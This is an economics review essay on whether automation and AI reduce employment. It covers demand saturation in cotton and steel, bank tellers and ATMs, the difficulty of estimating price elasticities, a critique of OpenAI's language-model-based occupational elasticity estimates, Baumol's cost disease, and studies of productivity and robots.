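Higher incomes are the most serious rival explanation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) even presents Bessen's own work as an argument about income, in which richer households may not want more cars or fridges but are likely to want more health care. A fixed income elasticity cannot explain cotton's rise and fall, because cloth would have to be a luxury in the nineteenth century and a necessity in the twentieth. But higher incomes could still produce a rise and a fall if people work down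 a list of wants as they grow richer, buying more of each product until they have enough. Bessen counters with evidence on timing. Cotton consumption soared after the power loom reached American mills in 1814, steel consumption grew after the Bessemer process was adopted in 1856, and car sales took off after the assembly line was introduced.

He also argues that prices changed much more than incomes. From 1810 to 2011, income per head rose thirtyfold while output per hour in cotton rose more than eight hundredfold. This comparison overstates his case. In his model the price is the wage divided by output per hour, so cloth became 800 times cheaper relative to wages. If wages rose about as fast as income per head, cloth became only about 27 times cheaper relative to other goods, and the rest of the change came from higher pay. The same calculation for steel gives a price about six times lower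 and incomes 17 times higher. Because the fitted curves depend on output per hour alone, they cannot separate the effects of prices and incomes, and when he added wages as a separate factor the results were too imprecise to distinguish them. An industry that automates on its own today can lower its price, but it does little to raise its customers' incomes.

If saturation explains the fall, newer technology should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than in industries whose products people still want much more of. He tested this on American industries from 1984 to 2007, using the share of work done by people who use computers. At average levels, computer use was associated with a decline in hours worked of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and growth of about 1 percent a year elsewhere. The evidence for a gap between manufacturing and other industries is stronger than the evidence for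 growth. When he compared each industry only with itself over time, more computer use was associated with fewer hours in both groups, though the losses were much larger in manufacturing.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The best-known example from services is the bank teller. The first American cash machine opened in 1969 at a branch of Chemical Bank on Long Island. There were about 100,000 machines in 1990 and 400,000 by 2015, according to the economist Timothy Taylor's blog, Conversable Economist (2015). The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, yet for decades the number of tellers did not fall.

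Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, explains that cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches grew by 43 percent. At those rates, 100 branches with 2,000 tellers became 143 branches with about 1,860, so the new branches made up for most of the loss but not all of it. Tellers also handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and other services, especially to small businesses.

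Saying that cash machines created teller jobs overstates their effect. The number of tellers doubled from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. But the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard, in Fortune (2026), describes the number as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010, which would put most of the growth in the 1970s, before the machines were common. Cash machines were also not the only reason for the new branches. During the 1980s and 1990s, many states relaxed rules that had limited where banks could open branches. Banks also opened branches to win customers from one another, so the number of branches could grow even if people did not want much more banking.

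In June 2011 President Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. Economists have often answered such claims by pointing to teller employment, but by 2011 the branches that had kept tellers employed were already closing. The number of American branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 (Keil and Ongena 2024, *The demise of branch banking*), and about 20,000 had gone by 2023 (Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan 2025, *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches*). There were 339,200 tellers in 2025, more than two-fifths fewer than in 2010, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects 294,500 in 2035 (*Tellers*).

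The number of tellers has therefore fallen by a larger percentage than the number of branches. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects both numbers to keep falling, because people deposit cheques by phone and newer machines let one teller serve customers at several branches by video. Narayanan and colleagues found that banks recently closed about 5 percent of branches a year in areas where depositors moved their money most readily for better interest rates, and less than 2 percent where depositors moved it least. Depositors who move their money more readily also tend to be more comfortable with digital banking.

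Phones do not fully explain why bank branches closed. Keil and Ongena found that a branch was more than three times as likely to close after a merger between banks with overlapping networks, and that banks with many bad loans also closed more branches. Closures were linked more closely to banks' internal technology than to online services for customers. These findings are associations, so they do not establish what caused the closures.

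Bank tellers and weavers lost work for different reasons. Weavers lost it because people had most of the cloth they wanted. Bank customers still needed to pay bills and deposit money, but they could now do it without a branch, so making branches cheaper to run no longer protected tellers' jobs. A curve fitted to the number of branches before 2009 would not have predicted this.

### When costs fall very fast

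Bessen points out that demand stops being elastic sooner when technology improves faster. On his cotton curve, starting from 1810, demand stays elastic until output per hour has risen about ninefold, and hours of work per head of population more than triple along the way. That takes about 75 years if output per hour grows 3 percent a year, and about five and a half years if it grows 50 percent a year. In the faster case, hours would be about 60 percent below their peak after another five and a half years. Hours rise and fall by the same amounts in both cases, but much more quickly in the second.

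This calculation assumes that buyers respond at once, but households took generations to go from one set of clothes to full closets and upholstered sofas, and their incomes grew in the meantime. If an industry's costs fall faster than its customers can find new uses for the product, it may shed workers before the extra demand arrives, or its employment may fall without rising first.

A short boom may also end before workers benefit much. According to Bessen, factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution and rose sharply only after employers standardised technical skills and training.

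## How strongly does demand respond to lower prices today?

Bessen could estimate demand for cotton cloth because the records cover nearly two centuries. Economists need the current price elasticity of demand for legal services, software and teaching to judge whether AI will add or remove jobs in those fields, and a small error in it can reverse the answer. If wages are the only cost, a 10 percent rise in productivity raises employment by about 2 percent when the elasticity is 1.2 and lowers it by about 2 percent when the elasticity is 0.8.

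### Why the figure is hard to measure

An elasticity measures how much sales change when only the price changes. In ordinary data, something else nearly always changes too. Hotels charge more in August because more people want rooms, so prices and sales rise together, and an analyst who ignored the increase in demand would wrongly conclude that higher prices raise sales.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a translation agency cuts its prices by 10 percent in a year when its clients start exporting, and its sales rise by 30 percent. The elasticity appears to be 3, but if the exports account for 25 of the 30 percentage points, it is really 0.5, and further productivity gains would reduce employment at the agency. Similarly, hospitals want more radiologists than they did before AI tools entered medical imaging, but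 Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* attributes part of the shortage to an ageing population, so the rise cannot be used to measure how many more scans people want when scans get cheaper.

The cleanest way to measure how sales respond to price is to set prices at random, because any systematic difference in sales then comes from the price. In *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, Bray and colleagues (2024) compared an experiment at a large grocery chain in the American Midwest with estimates from observational data, and the two did not match. Experiments also have weaknesses. An evaluator of the study pointed out that the tested products sold better than average, and that shoppers may barely react if some prices go up while others go down, because the whole basket seems to cost the same.

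The effect of price on demand is easier to measure for groceries, which have posted prices and enormous numbers of sales, than for legal work, where firms often negotiate fees client by client. Where nobody can run an experiment, economists look for something that changes sellers' costs without changing what buyers want, as a bad wheat harvest does for bread. AI doesn't serve this purpose when customers can use it too. The program that lowers a translation agency's costs also lets its clients translate their own emails, so the agency's price falls at the same time as its customers' willingness to pay, and the sales figures combine the effects of both.

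Buyers also take time to respond. If lawyers' fees fall, a company may send a few more contracts for review this year, but may need several years to start a line of business that was too risky when each review cost thousands of dollars. Early figures then understate the eventual response. They can also overstate it, because shoppers stock up during a sale and buy less afterwards. The *Plant-Based Meat Substitution Pivotal Question* from The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, lists stockpiling among the problems with estimates from shop data. It also cautions that an elasticity estimated near current prices may not predict the effect of a 20 percent cut.

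The imaginary town that bought cloth shows how far off such a prediction can be. At $5 a yard, the town bought 500 yards and the elasticity was 1. Anyone who assumed the elasticity would stay at 1 would predict sales of 1,250 yards at $2, but the town bought 800 at that price and would use only 1,000 if cloth were free. AI may cut the cost of some work by much more than 20 percent.

Quality changes along with price, which makes the response of demand harder to measure. If a lawyer reviews a contract in an hour instead of a week for the same fee, clients may order more reviews. Economists can't divide the percentage change in sales by the percentage change in price, because the price hasn't changed. They can instead treat the improvement as a price cut, but someone first has to judge how much better the service is. If it is 20 percent better for the same fee, it costs about 17 percent less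 per unit of quality.

Buyers pay for products, and few products correspond to a single occupation. A hospital bill covers the work of nurses, cleaners and accountants and the use of scanners, with no separate price for the accountants' work. The effect on accountants depends on their share of the hospital's costs and on how easily the hospital can replace them, as the cost-share formula showed. *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change* (Carpena and Galle, 2026) models a whole economy in which technology improves in particular occupations. In this model, the effect on wages depends on the elasticity of final demand, on how readily firms substitute between inputs and on how readily workers change occupations. Even a perfect estimate of demand would therefore be only one of the numbers needed to calculate the effect on wages.

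### Patients and teachers

In the best-known experiment on the price of a service, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, randomly assigned families to health insurance plans between 1974 and 1982. Some plans made care free, and others charged families as much as 95 percent of their bills, up to a yearly limit. Families that had to pay more used less care, and RAND's researchers estimated an elasticity of about 0.2. This means that a 10 percent fall in what patients pay would increase their use of care by about 2 percent, far too little to keep employment steady if health workers became 10 percent more productive.

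The experiment changed the patient's share of the bill, whereas AI would change the cost of providing care. Insurers or hospitals may keep the savings, so patients may see little change in price. A single figure for how demand responds to price is also somewhat artificial, because care became free for any family that reached the yearly limit. Many treatments that people might now buy more of were not available in the 1970s.

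Teachers' pay is the easiest price to observe in schooling. In *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2025) estimated how many teachers Pennsylvania's public school districts hire as teachers become more expensive. They assumed that each district divides a fixed budget between teachers and everything else, such as buildings, computers and other staff. They then related that split to the average cost of a teacher, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes common to all districts in a given year. They settled on an elasticity of 0.72, meaning that a district hires 0.72 percent fewer teachers when teachers cost 1 percent more. Other versions of the calculation gave elasticities from 0.68 to 0.80.

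This estimate assumes a fixed school budget, so it doesn't measure how much more schooling voters or parents would want if it became cheaper. If schooling costs 1 percent less to provide, the district can provide 1 percent more of it on the same budget, which makes the elasticity of demand for schooling exactly one.

In the cost-share formula, the elasticity of demand for teachers' work is sη + (1 − s)σ, where s is teachers' share of spending, η is the elasticity of demand for schooling and σ measures how easily districts swap teachers for other inputs. The regressions imply that σ is between 0.54 and 0.59 and that s is about 0.39. If η is one and σ is 0.54, the elasticity is 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.54, or 0.72. The formula then implies that if AI made teachers 10 percent more productive and budgets stayed the same, districts would employ about 3 percent fewer teachers and spend the savings on other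 things.

### OpenAI's estimates

Because measurements are scarce, Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, asked a language model for estimates instead. The report, which OpenAI published in April 2026, covers more than 900 occupations that account for 99.7 percent of American employment.

For each occupation, Richmond assembled a profile from O*NET, an American database that describes the tasks in each job. The model had to identify what the occupation produces and suppose that lower production costs cut the price customers pay for it by 10 percent, while quality and scope stay the same. It then estimated how much more people, firms and governments would want over the next two to three years. Richmond calls the model GPT-5.4 in the main text and GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller version, in the appendix.

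The model's elasticity estimates were 0.3 to 0.45 for teachers, 0.7 for childcare workers, and 0.8 for home health aides and housekeeping cleaners. Software developers and graphic designers were among the highest, on a chart whose scale runs to 1.8. Richmond lists home health aides with firefighters among the least elastic occupations, which is inconsistent with the aides' estimate being about twice the teachers'.

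Richmond then combined the elasticities with two other measures. Exposure is the share of an occupation's working time spent on tasks AI could affect. "Human necessity" marks jobs that need a person because the law requires a licence or somebody accountable, because the service depends on trust or care, or because the work is physical. An occupation with high exposure counts as growing if demand looks elastic enough. If not, it goes into the "reorganise" group when people remain essential to it, and into the high-risk group when they do not. Jobs in the "reorganise" group still need workers, but possibly fewer.

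| Group | Share of US jobs | Working time AI could affect | Working time already reflected in ChatGPT use | Unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% to 3.6% |
| Will reorganise | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% to 3.2% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% to 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% to 5.1% |

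Richmond warns that these groups are not forecasts of job losses. Elasticity determines which highly exposed jobs grow, but Richmond calls it the "least directly observed object" in the framework. Richmond presents the ChatGPT data as validation, but people use ChatGPT almost as much for the work of the growing jobs as for the work of the high-risk ones. The data are evidence that people use AI where it can do the work, but not that customers will want more of that work. Unemployment does not separate the two groups either, since it rose by 0.3 points in both, and by twice as much in the jobs that Richmond expected to change least. It may be too early for unemployment to show a difference.

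The model's instructions also shaped its answers. Richmond told it to keep an elasticity close to zero where public budgets, insurance payments, licensing or legal mandates limit the quantity, and to raise it where lower prices would bring in new buyers or more frequent use. These rules are sensible, but they mean that a low figure for teachers, whom public budgets pay, comes partly from Richmond's instructions. The model was probably also trained on a good deal of economics, so when its figures for care and cleaning work agree with published views that demand for such work is inelastic, the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

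Richmond's other comparison with published research uses a Pennsylvania estimate for teachers, which the report mistakenly places in Wisconsin. That estimate, 0.72, is roughly double the model's 0.3 to 0.45, so it is odd to call the figures largely consistent. They disagree less than this gap suggests, though, because the Pennsylvania figure is a response to teachers' pay and the model's is a response to the price of schooling. If the model's figures are used as η in the cost-share formula, with Pennsylvania's values for s and σ, the response of demand for teachers is about 0.45 to 0.5. The remaining gap comes from the Pennsylvania estimate's assumption that school budgets are fixed. Neither figure is based on measurements of how much more schooling people would buy, so the comparison cannot show which is closer to the truth. Neither of Richmond's comparisons covers software or design, where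 the model's figures are highest and matter most to the forecast of growing employment.

Richmond describes the method as in the spirit of *GPT as a Measurement Tool* by Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026). They built GABRIEL, a software package that uses GPT to rate texts, for instance on how favourable a speech is to innovation. They tested it on more than 1,000 tasks that people had already annotated and found its ratings generally indistinguishable from those of human evaluators.

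That is good evidence that GPT can read a speech as people do. Estimating a price response is different, because human raters would be guessing too. A fair test would have the model predict the results of experiments in which researchers varied the prices of services at random, and check how often it correctly places the elasticity above or below one. The test would have to exclude results the model could have read in training.

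OpenAI, which supported the research by Asirvatham and colleagues, has an interest in how people judge AI's effect on jobs. The results are not flattering, since 42 percent of American jobs fall into the two groups where employment may shrink. But outsiders cannot rerun the comparison with ChatGPT use because the usage data belong to the company. Richmond also left further checks on the method to a later technical appendix.

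Even an accurate answer from the model would apply only to a modest price cut. Richmond accepts that AI could eventually make some output so cheap and abundant that demand no longer keeps up, which would reduce employment in the occupations that produce it.

### Collecting better data

The economist Alex Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect more real-time economic data, according to *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). This proposal too comes from someone with a post at an AI company. Imas teaches at the University of Chicago and is Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted when introducing an interview.

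Imas and a co-author explain in a Substack post on automation that demand data matter because exposure scores leave out the elasticity of demand in each sector. If two jobs have the same score, one may grow while the other shrinks.

To estimate those elasticities, researchers would need prices and quantities for particular services, some knowledge of why each price changed, and the hours worked to provide the services. American official statistics fall well short of this. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, describes federal data on unemployment, wages and job openings as fragmented, often late and hard to link. Surveys of firms often record only whether they use AI, and do not link that to what happened to their workers.

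Economists are trying to fill some of these gaps by scraping data from the internet and interviewing workers regularly, Yank-Jacobs reports. These methods can show sooner that an occupation is shrinking, but they do not isolate the effect of a lower price. A translation agency could do that with the grocer's method, by quoting randomly varied fees to new clients and recording who accepts. The agency would also have to be willing to publish the results, which its competitors would want to see.

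## When one industry needs fewer workers, do jobs appear elsewhere?

When an industry automates, it cuts jobs if lower prices lead customers to buy only a little more. Whether total employment also falls depends on other industries. In the bakery town, customers used the money they saved on bread to buy haircuts and café lunches, and the new jobs for barbers and cooks made up for the lost bakery jobs.

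Other industries can also gain as customers or suppliers of the one that automates. A sandwich shop that pays half as much for bread can lower its prices, sell more sandwiches and hire staff. A flour mill sells more flour if the bakery sells more loaves, but less if the new machine reduces waste. If the bakery keeps part of the saving as profit or pays it out in wages, its owners or workers can spend more on holidays or dentists.

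Lower prices, higher wages and higher profits all come from the same savings. A bakery that saves $2 on a loaf can divide the $2 among them, but it cannot put the full $2 toward each. Counting the full $2 as both a lower price and higher income would count the gain twice.

### One hundred workers and two industries

Suppose an island has 100 workers, who each earn $20 a day and spend all of it. Fifty of them each make one garment a day, and the other 50 each give one lesson a day. Garments and lessons cost $20 each, and the islanders always want one lesson with every garment, whatever the prices.

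A new machine then lets each garment worker make two garments a day, and the price of a garment falls to $10. The islanders can now buy as many garments as before for $500 and as many lessons as before for $1,000, which leaves $500 of their $2,000. Making that many garments takes only 25 workers, so 25 people are free to do something else.

A garment and a lesson together now cost $30, so the $500 buys about 17 more of each. Making the extra garments takes about eight workers, and teaching the extra lessons takes about 17. The clothing industry ends up with 33 workers and teaching with 67. The island now produces about 67 garments and 67 lessons a day, a third more than the 50 of each it produced before.

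All 100 people have work again only because total spending stayed at $2,000. As in the bakery town, somebody has to keep spending while the displaced workers look for jobs.

If spending does keep up, the machine can go on improving without reducing the number of jobs:

| Garments per worker per day | Garment workers | Teachers | Garments and lessons per day (each) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
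| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 11% |
| 16 | 6 | 94 | 94 | 6% |

The clothing industry nearly disappears, although it is the one that improved. Growth also slows, because more and more of the island's work is teaching, which has not become any faster. With 100 workers, the island can never have more than 100 lessons a day.

The American economist William Baumol set out this mechanism in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He divided the economy into activities where output per hour rises steadily and activities where it rises only occasionally. He thought the difference lay in what buyers pay for. People who buy an air conditioner don't care how many hours of work went into it, so a factory can keep cutting those hours. In teaching or live music, the work is itself the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five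 players two and a half hours of labour in total, and an audience would object to any attempt to reduce it.

Wages in the two kinds of activity cannot keep growing further apart, because workers would leave the one that paid less. If wages everywhere and factory productivity both rise by 2 percent a year, the cost of factory goods stays the same, while the cost of a concert rises by 2 percent a year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. On the island, a lesson cost as much as one garment at the start and as much as 16 at the end, though teachers work the same way as before.

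### What happens when buyers can switch

Few people buy clothes and lessons in a fixed one-to-one ratio. As clothes became cheaper relative to lessons, many would buy more clothes and take fewer lessons, so fewer jobs would move to teaching.

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derived a formula for an economy with any number of industries. Let ε (epsilon) be the elasticity of substitution between garments and lessons. If productivity in clothing rises by 1 percent and teaching does not change, garments become 1 percent cheaper relative to lessons. The islanders then buy ε percent more garments per lesson, but each garment takes 1 percent less work. The number of garment workers per teacher therefore changes by

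ε − 1 percent.

The condition is similar to the one for a single industry, but it uses the elasticity of substitution instead of the price elasticity of demand. The next table applies this condition to the first doubling of garment productivity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Garment workers | Teachers | Garments per day | Lessons per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 33 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
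| 0.5 | 41 | 59 | 83 | 59 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 | 133 | 33 |

When the products are easy substitutes, as in the last row, the industry that automates attracts workers and the other one shrinks. Baumol expected some slow-improving trades to shrink in this way. Handmade pottery and made-to-measure clothes had shrunk to a luxury market, and theatres were struggling. Retailing and higher education kept growing because people kept buying them as prices rose, or bought more as they became richer.

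Both tables have 100 workers in every row because the model assumes full employment. Ngai and Pissarides take the size of the workforce as given and assume that people can move freely between industries. Their formula therefore predicts where jobs will go if everybody finds one, but it isn't evidence that everybody will.

For broad categories such as manufactured goods and services, the evidence favours an elasticity below one. Ngai and Pissarides cite research by Kravis and colleagues, who found that the real quantities of goods and services people consumed stayed in fairly constant proportion while spending and employment shifted a good deal. A low elasticity produces this pattern because buyers keep the quantities in proportion and spend more and more on the product whose price rises. Their published paper, *Structural change in a multi-sector model of growth* (2007), concludes that workers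 who make consumer products gradually move to the industry with the slowest productivity growth. Switching may still be easy within a category, and if people can replace a slow-improving service with a faster-improving one, the slowest-improving service need not absorb all the workers.

Ngai and Pissarides agree with Baumol about where jobs go but reject his prediction that growth must fall towards zero. Baumol left machinery out of his model for simplicity. When they include it, manufacturing keeps part of its workforce to build the machines that every industry uses, and growth never falls below a positive rate. Part of the disagreement arises because they measure total output in manufactured goods. On the island, everybody's wages for a day buy twice as many garments after each improvement, but never more than 100 lessons.

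### Engel's law and the decline of farm work

Ngai and Pissarides also compared their model with the long-run movement of American workers out of farming and into manufacturing and services. The model matched the broad trends well, but farm employment fell faster than it predicted. They suggested that demand for food may rise more slowly than income, whereas their model assumed that demand for every product rises in proportion to income.

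In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel published what is now called Engel's law, that richer households spend a smaller share of their budgets on food. A family whose income doubles does not eat twice as much, so the income elasticity of food is below one. Economic growth therefore moves jobs out of farming even when farm productivity grows no faster than productivity in other industries and the relative price of food stays the same.

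If output per worker and incomes both rise by 2 percent a year in every industry, and the income elasticity of food is 0.5, each person buys 1 percent more food a year. Farms then need 1 percent fewer workers per head of population. Over a century, this would cut the farm share of American workers from 41 percent, its level in 1900, to about 15 percent. The actual share in 2000 was about 2 percent, a fall of 3 percent a year. On these assumptions, Engel's law accounts for about a third of the yearly decline. Faster growth in output per worker on farms than elsewhere could explain much of the rest, since people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Trade in food also mattered.

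Farm productivity rose fast even before tractors. Bessen cites estimates that output per hour in American corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6 percent a year from the mid-nineteenth century to the first decade of the twentieth. After 55 years of growth at 2.4 percent, a harvest that had taken 100 hours of work would take about 27.

Bessen uses these figures to argue that productivity differences alone don't decide where people work. Output per hour grew faster in cotton mills, at about 3 percent a year, than in grain farming. If people had wanted food and cloth in fixed proportions, workers should have moved from the mills to the farms. They moved the other way, partly because demand for cloth was still elastic. Workers who leave an industry today also need another industry with strong demand, and the model does not guarantee that one exists.

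### Rich countries since 1970

*Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) is the largest attempt to add up job losses and the gains that offset them. It covers 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. It measures technical progress by *total factor productivity*, the growth in output that extra workers and capital do not account for. This includes gains from better management and materials as well as automation, so the results describe productivity growth in general.

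A country's own productivity figures are calculated partly from its employment and wages, so comparing them with its employment would create a false link. Autor and Salomons instead used the average productivity growth of the same industry in the other countries, and followed employment for five years after each change.

An industry whose productivity grew 2.6 percent more than others lost about 1 percent of its jobs relative to them. This is less than the 2.6 percent it would have lost if sales had not changed, so extra sales saved more than half of the jobs at risk. The same productivity gain among an industry's suppliers raised the industry's employment by about 1 percent. Gains among its customers made almost no difference. Autor and Salomons combined these results with the link between national output and employment to estimate the average effect of productivity growth on jobs in the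 whole economy:

| Where the effect arises | Change in total employment per year |
|---|---|
| The industry that became more productive | −0.22% |
| Industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| Industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
| All industries, through higher national income | +0.30% |
| Net effect | +0.48% |

Over 37 years, the improving industries lost jobs equal to about 8 percent of total employment, but the net effect across all industries was a gain of almost a fifth. Much of the job growth in industries that buy from them came from progress in telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport, because many labour-intensive services depend on these industries. Autor and Salomons also cite research by Alexopoulos and Cohen, which found that new technology raised productivity and lowered unemployment in the United States between 1909 and 1949.

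The positive total is much less certain than the losses. To estimate the effect of national income, Autor and Salomons related employment in each industry to output in the rest of the economy, without allowing for the business cycle or for trends in each country. Output and employment rise together in a boom whatever the cause, so their estimate probably includes jobs that productivity did not create. Without that estimate, the net effect is still positive but falls to about 0.18 percent a year.

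In a comment published with the study, the economist Richard Rogerson objected to building a national total from industry data. Trade, for example, may affect the same industry differently in different countries, and researchers could mistake its effects for those of technology. He also pointed out that the calculation leaves out how much people want to work. Higher pay makes an hour of work more rewarding, but it also lets people afford more leisure. In Rogerson's example these two effects cancel exactly, so total employment does not depend on productivity.

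In a second comment, John Haltiwanger, another economist, questioned the use of productivity to measure technological progress. In the American data, productivity fell over the whole period in 45 percent of the industries, and it is hard to believe that their technology got worse. He also doubted that five years is long enough to see the job losses. After an important invention, firms may enter an industry and experiment for years before the weaker ones close and their workers lose their jobs.

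These objections leave the net number of jobs uncertain, but they give no reason to think that the losses in the improving industries spread to the rest of the economy. Total hours worked grew in nearly all of the 19 countries in every decade.

Labour's share of income did not recover in the same way. Autor and Salomons estimate that productivity growth lowered it by 0.27 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the whole period. The average share was about 67 percent, so this was a fall of roughly 6 percentage points. About half of the fall arose in the industries that became more productive, and none of the links to other industries reversed it. The additional jobs elsewhere generated profits and rents as well as wages.

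In most industries, the shift of spending from factories to services helped labour's share of income, since services usually pay out more of their income as wages. Real estate outweighed these gains, because its share of the economy grew and very little of its income goes to workers. Without real estate, the shift would have raised labour's share slightly.

Faster productivity growth did not reduce the share of an industry's income paid to workers in the 1970s, but it did from the 1980s onwards. Autor and Salomons suggest that technology began to replace more labour around then. Their estimates don't explain why labour's share fell even faster after 2000, when productivity growth slowed.

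### Jobs won from competitors

Studies of individual firms often find that firms that automate hire more people. Studies of French, Spanish and Dutch firms have found that companies that adopt robots often grow while their competitors shrink, so an industry can lose jobs overall even when the firms that automate are hiring.

Suppose a town has two bakeries that each sell 2,000 loaves a week and employ 20 bakers. One buys a machine that raises each baker's weekly output from 100 loaves to 125, and it cuts its price. Its sales rise to 3,000 loaves, so it needs 24 bakers. Some of the new customers used to buy from the other bakery, which now sells 1,200 loaves and needs 12 bakers. Together the bakeries sell 5 percent more bread with 10 percent fewer bakers.

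A researcher who compares the two bakeries sees employment grow by 20 percent at the one with the machine and fall by 40 percent at the one without. This does not show that machines create jobs, because the second bakery lost its customers as a result of the first bakery's machine. Its losses therefore do not measure what would have happened without the technology. If it buys the same machine, the two may share the market again at 2,100 loaves each, with about 17 bakers apiece. The same caution applies to comparisons of firms that do and do not use AI.

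Haltiwanger reconciled the two sets of findings by pointing to this kind of movement between firms. Successful firms hire workers, but need fewer than the unsuccessful firms that shrink or close. He cited research showing that labour's share fell within industries mostly because sales moved between firms, while the typical firm did not cut the share it paid its workers.

Adopting new technology does not always displace workers. Autor and colleagues cite Hirvonen and colleagues (2025) as a prominent counterexample to the link between new technology and a falling labour share. A firm can grow without replacing its workers if it uses machines to make something it could not make before. A bakery that buys an oven for a new kind of pastry may need as many people per dollar of sales as it did for bread. If its customers would otherwise have bought imports, the new jobs do not come at the expense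 of other local bakeries.

### Robots in American and German regions

A regional study includes nearby competitors, as well as businesses such as cafés that open when shoppers have more money to spend. It can therefore measure some offsets that a study of firms or a single industry leaves out.

Researchers have usually lacked counts of the robots in each region, so they estimate them from the region's mix of industries. If a tenth of a county's workers make cars, and the national car industry has added 100 robots per thousand workers, car making adds ten robots per thousand workers to the county's predicted exposure. Researchers do the same for every other industry, add up the results and compare employment in regions with high and low exposure.

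In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo applied this method to American *commuting zones*, areas within which most people both live and work. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. If three-fifths of the population have jobs, there are about 1,670 people for every thousand workers, so each robot eliminates about three jobs. Before 1990, the areas that later had the most robots followed similar trends to other areas, so it is less likely that they were already declining for other reasons.

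According to a summary of *Robots and Jobs*, the earlier working paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), each robot reduces employment in the local labour market by 5.6 workers. Local losses can exceed national ones because the gains spread more widely. A robot in a Michigan car plant reduces work in Michigan, but it also makes cars cheaper in Texas, where buyers spend what they save. Such gains are hard to measure by comparing regions, because car prices fall in regions both with and without robots.

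In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) repeated the American analysis for 402 German counties between 1994 and 2014. Germany had many more robots per worker than the United States, and its car industry added over 100 robots per thousand workers. Yet counties with more robots did not lose jobs overall. They lost factory jobs, at about half the American rate, and gained as many service jobs, especially in local firms that serve other businesses.

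In *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs. The total was roughly 275,000 jobs over the two decades, or 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment. The factories mostly shrank by hiring fewer young people, who started their careers in services instead.

Both teams used the same method, so the method is unlikely to explain the difference between the two countries. Dauth and colleagues think labour market institutions are part of the explanation. Within Germany, factory job losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions. This fits that explanation, though regions with strong unions may differ in other ways, such as the kinds of firms they have. The German result is for regions, and Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues note in the slides for a 2018 talk, *Adjusting to Robots*,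 that going from regions to the whole country requires a model.

Results from other robot studies also differ. Autor and Salomons report that Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries, found higher productivity and wages and no measurable change in total hours. Chiacchio and colleagues applied the regional method to the European Union and found lower employment, as in the United States, but no fall in wages. Robots can also shift many jobs between industries while having almost no effect on the total, as they did in Germany.

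Dauth and colleagues also report in their slides that robots raised German productivity but lowered wages and labour's share of income. Labour's share fell even though service jobs made up for the number of factory jobs lost.

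## How do new tasks restore the demand for labour?

Cheaper goods and new spending can replace lost jobs without restoring labour's share of income, as happened in the German regions with many robots. The share matters because

total pay = output × labour share.

Economists often measure the demand for labour by total pay, which is the number of workers multiplied by their average pay. Total pay grows as fast as output only while labour's share of output stays the same.

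In conventional models, firms replace labour gradually as machines get cheaper. Autor and colleagues point out that these models cannot easily explain the recent fall in labour's share of American income, because firms would have to replace workers with machines much more readily than most economists believe they do. But replacement can be abrupt. Between 1920 and 1940 the telephone company AT&T introduced mechanical switching one city at a time, and the number of local operators in those cities fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade.

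### A range of one hundred tasks

*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) describes production as a range of tasks, ordered from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. For each task, firms use people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

Suppose an economy has 100 tasks and spends the same amount on each, whatever their prices. Machines do tasks 1 to 40 and people do tasks 41 to 100, so people earn 60 percent of income. Engineers then build machines that do tasks 41 to 45 more cheaply than people. People now do only 55 tasks, so their share of income falls to 55 percent. Economists call the resulting loss of demand for labour the *displacement effect*.

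The machines also lower costs, so the economy can produce more, and this raises the demand for labour in the other 55 tasks. This increase in demand is called the *productivity effect*. People earned 60 when output was 100. With a 55 percent share, they earn 60 again only if output rises by 9.1 percent, to 109.1.

New tasks extend the other end of the range. Suppose firms introduce five tasks, numbered 101 to 105, that people do more cheaply than machines. These replace tasks 1 to 5, which are old machine processes that firms no longer need. The range now runs from 6 to 105, with machines doing 40 tasks and people doing 60, so labour's share is back at 60 percent. This increase in demand for labour is called the *reinstatement effect*. Total pay now rises by the same percentage as output.

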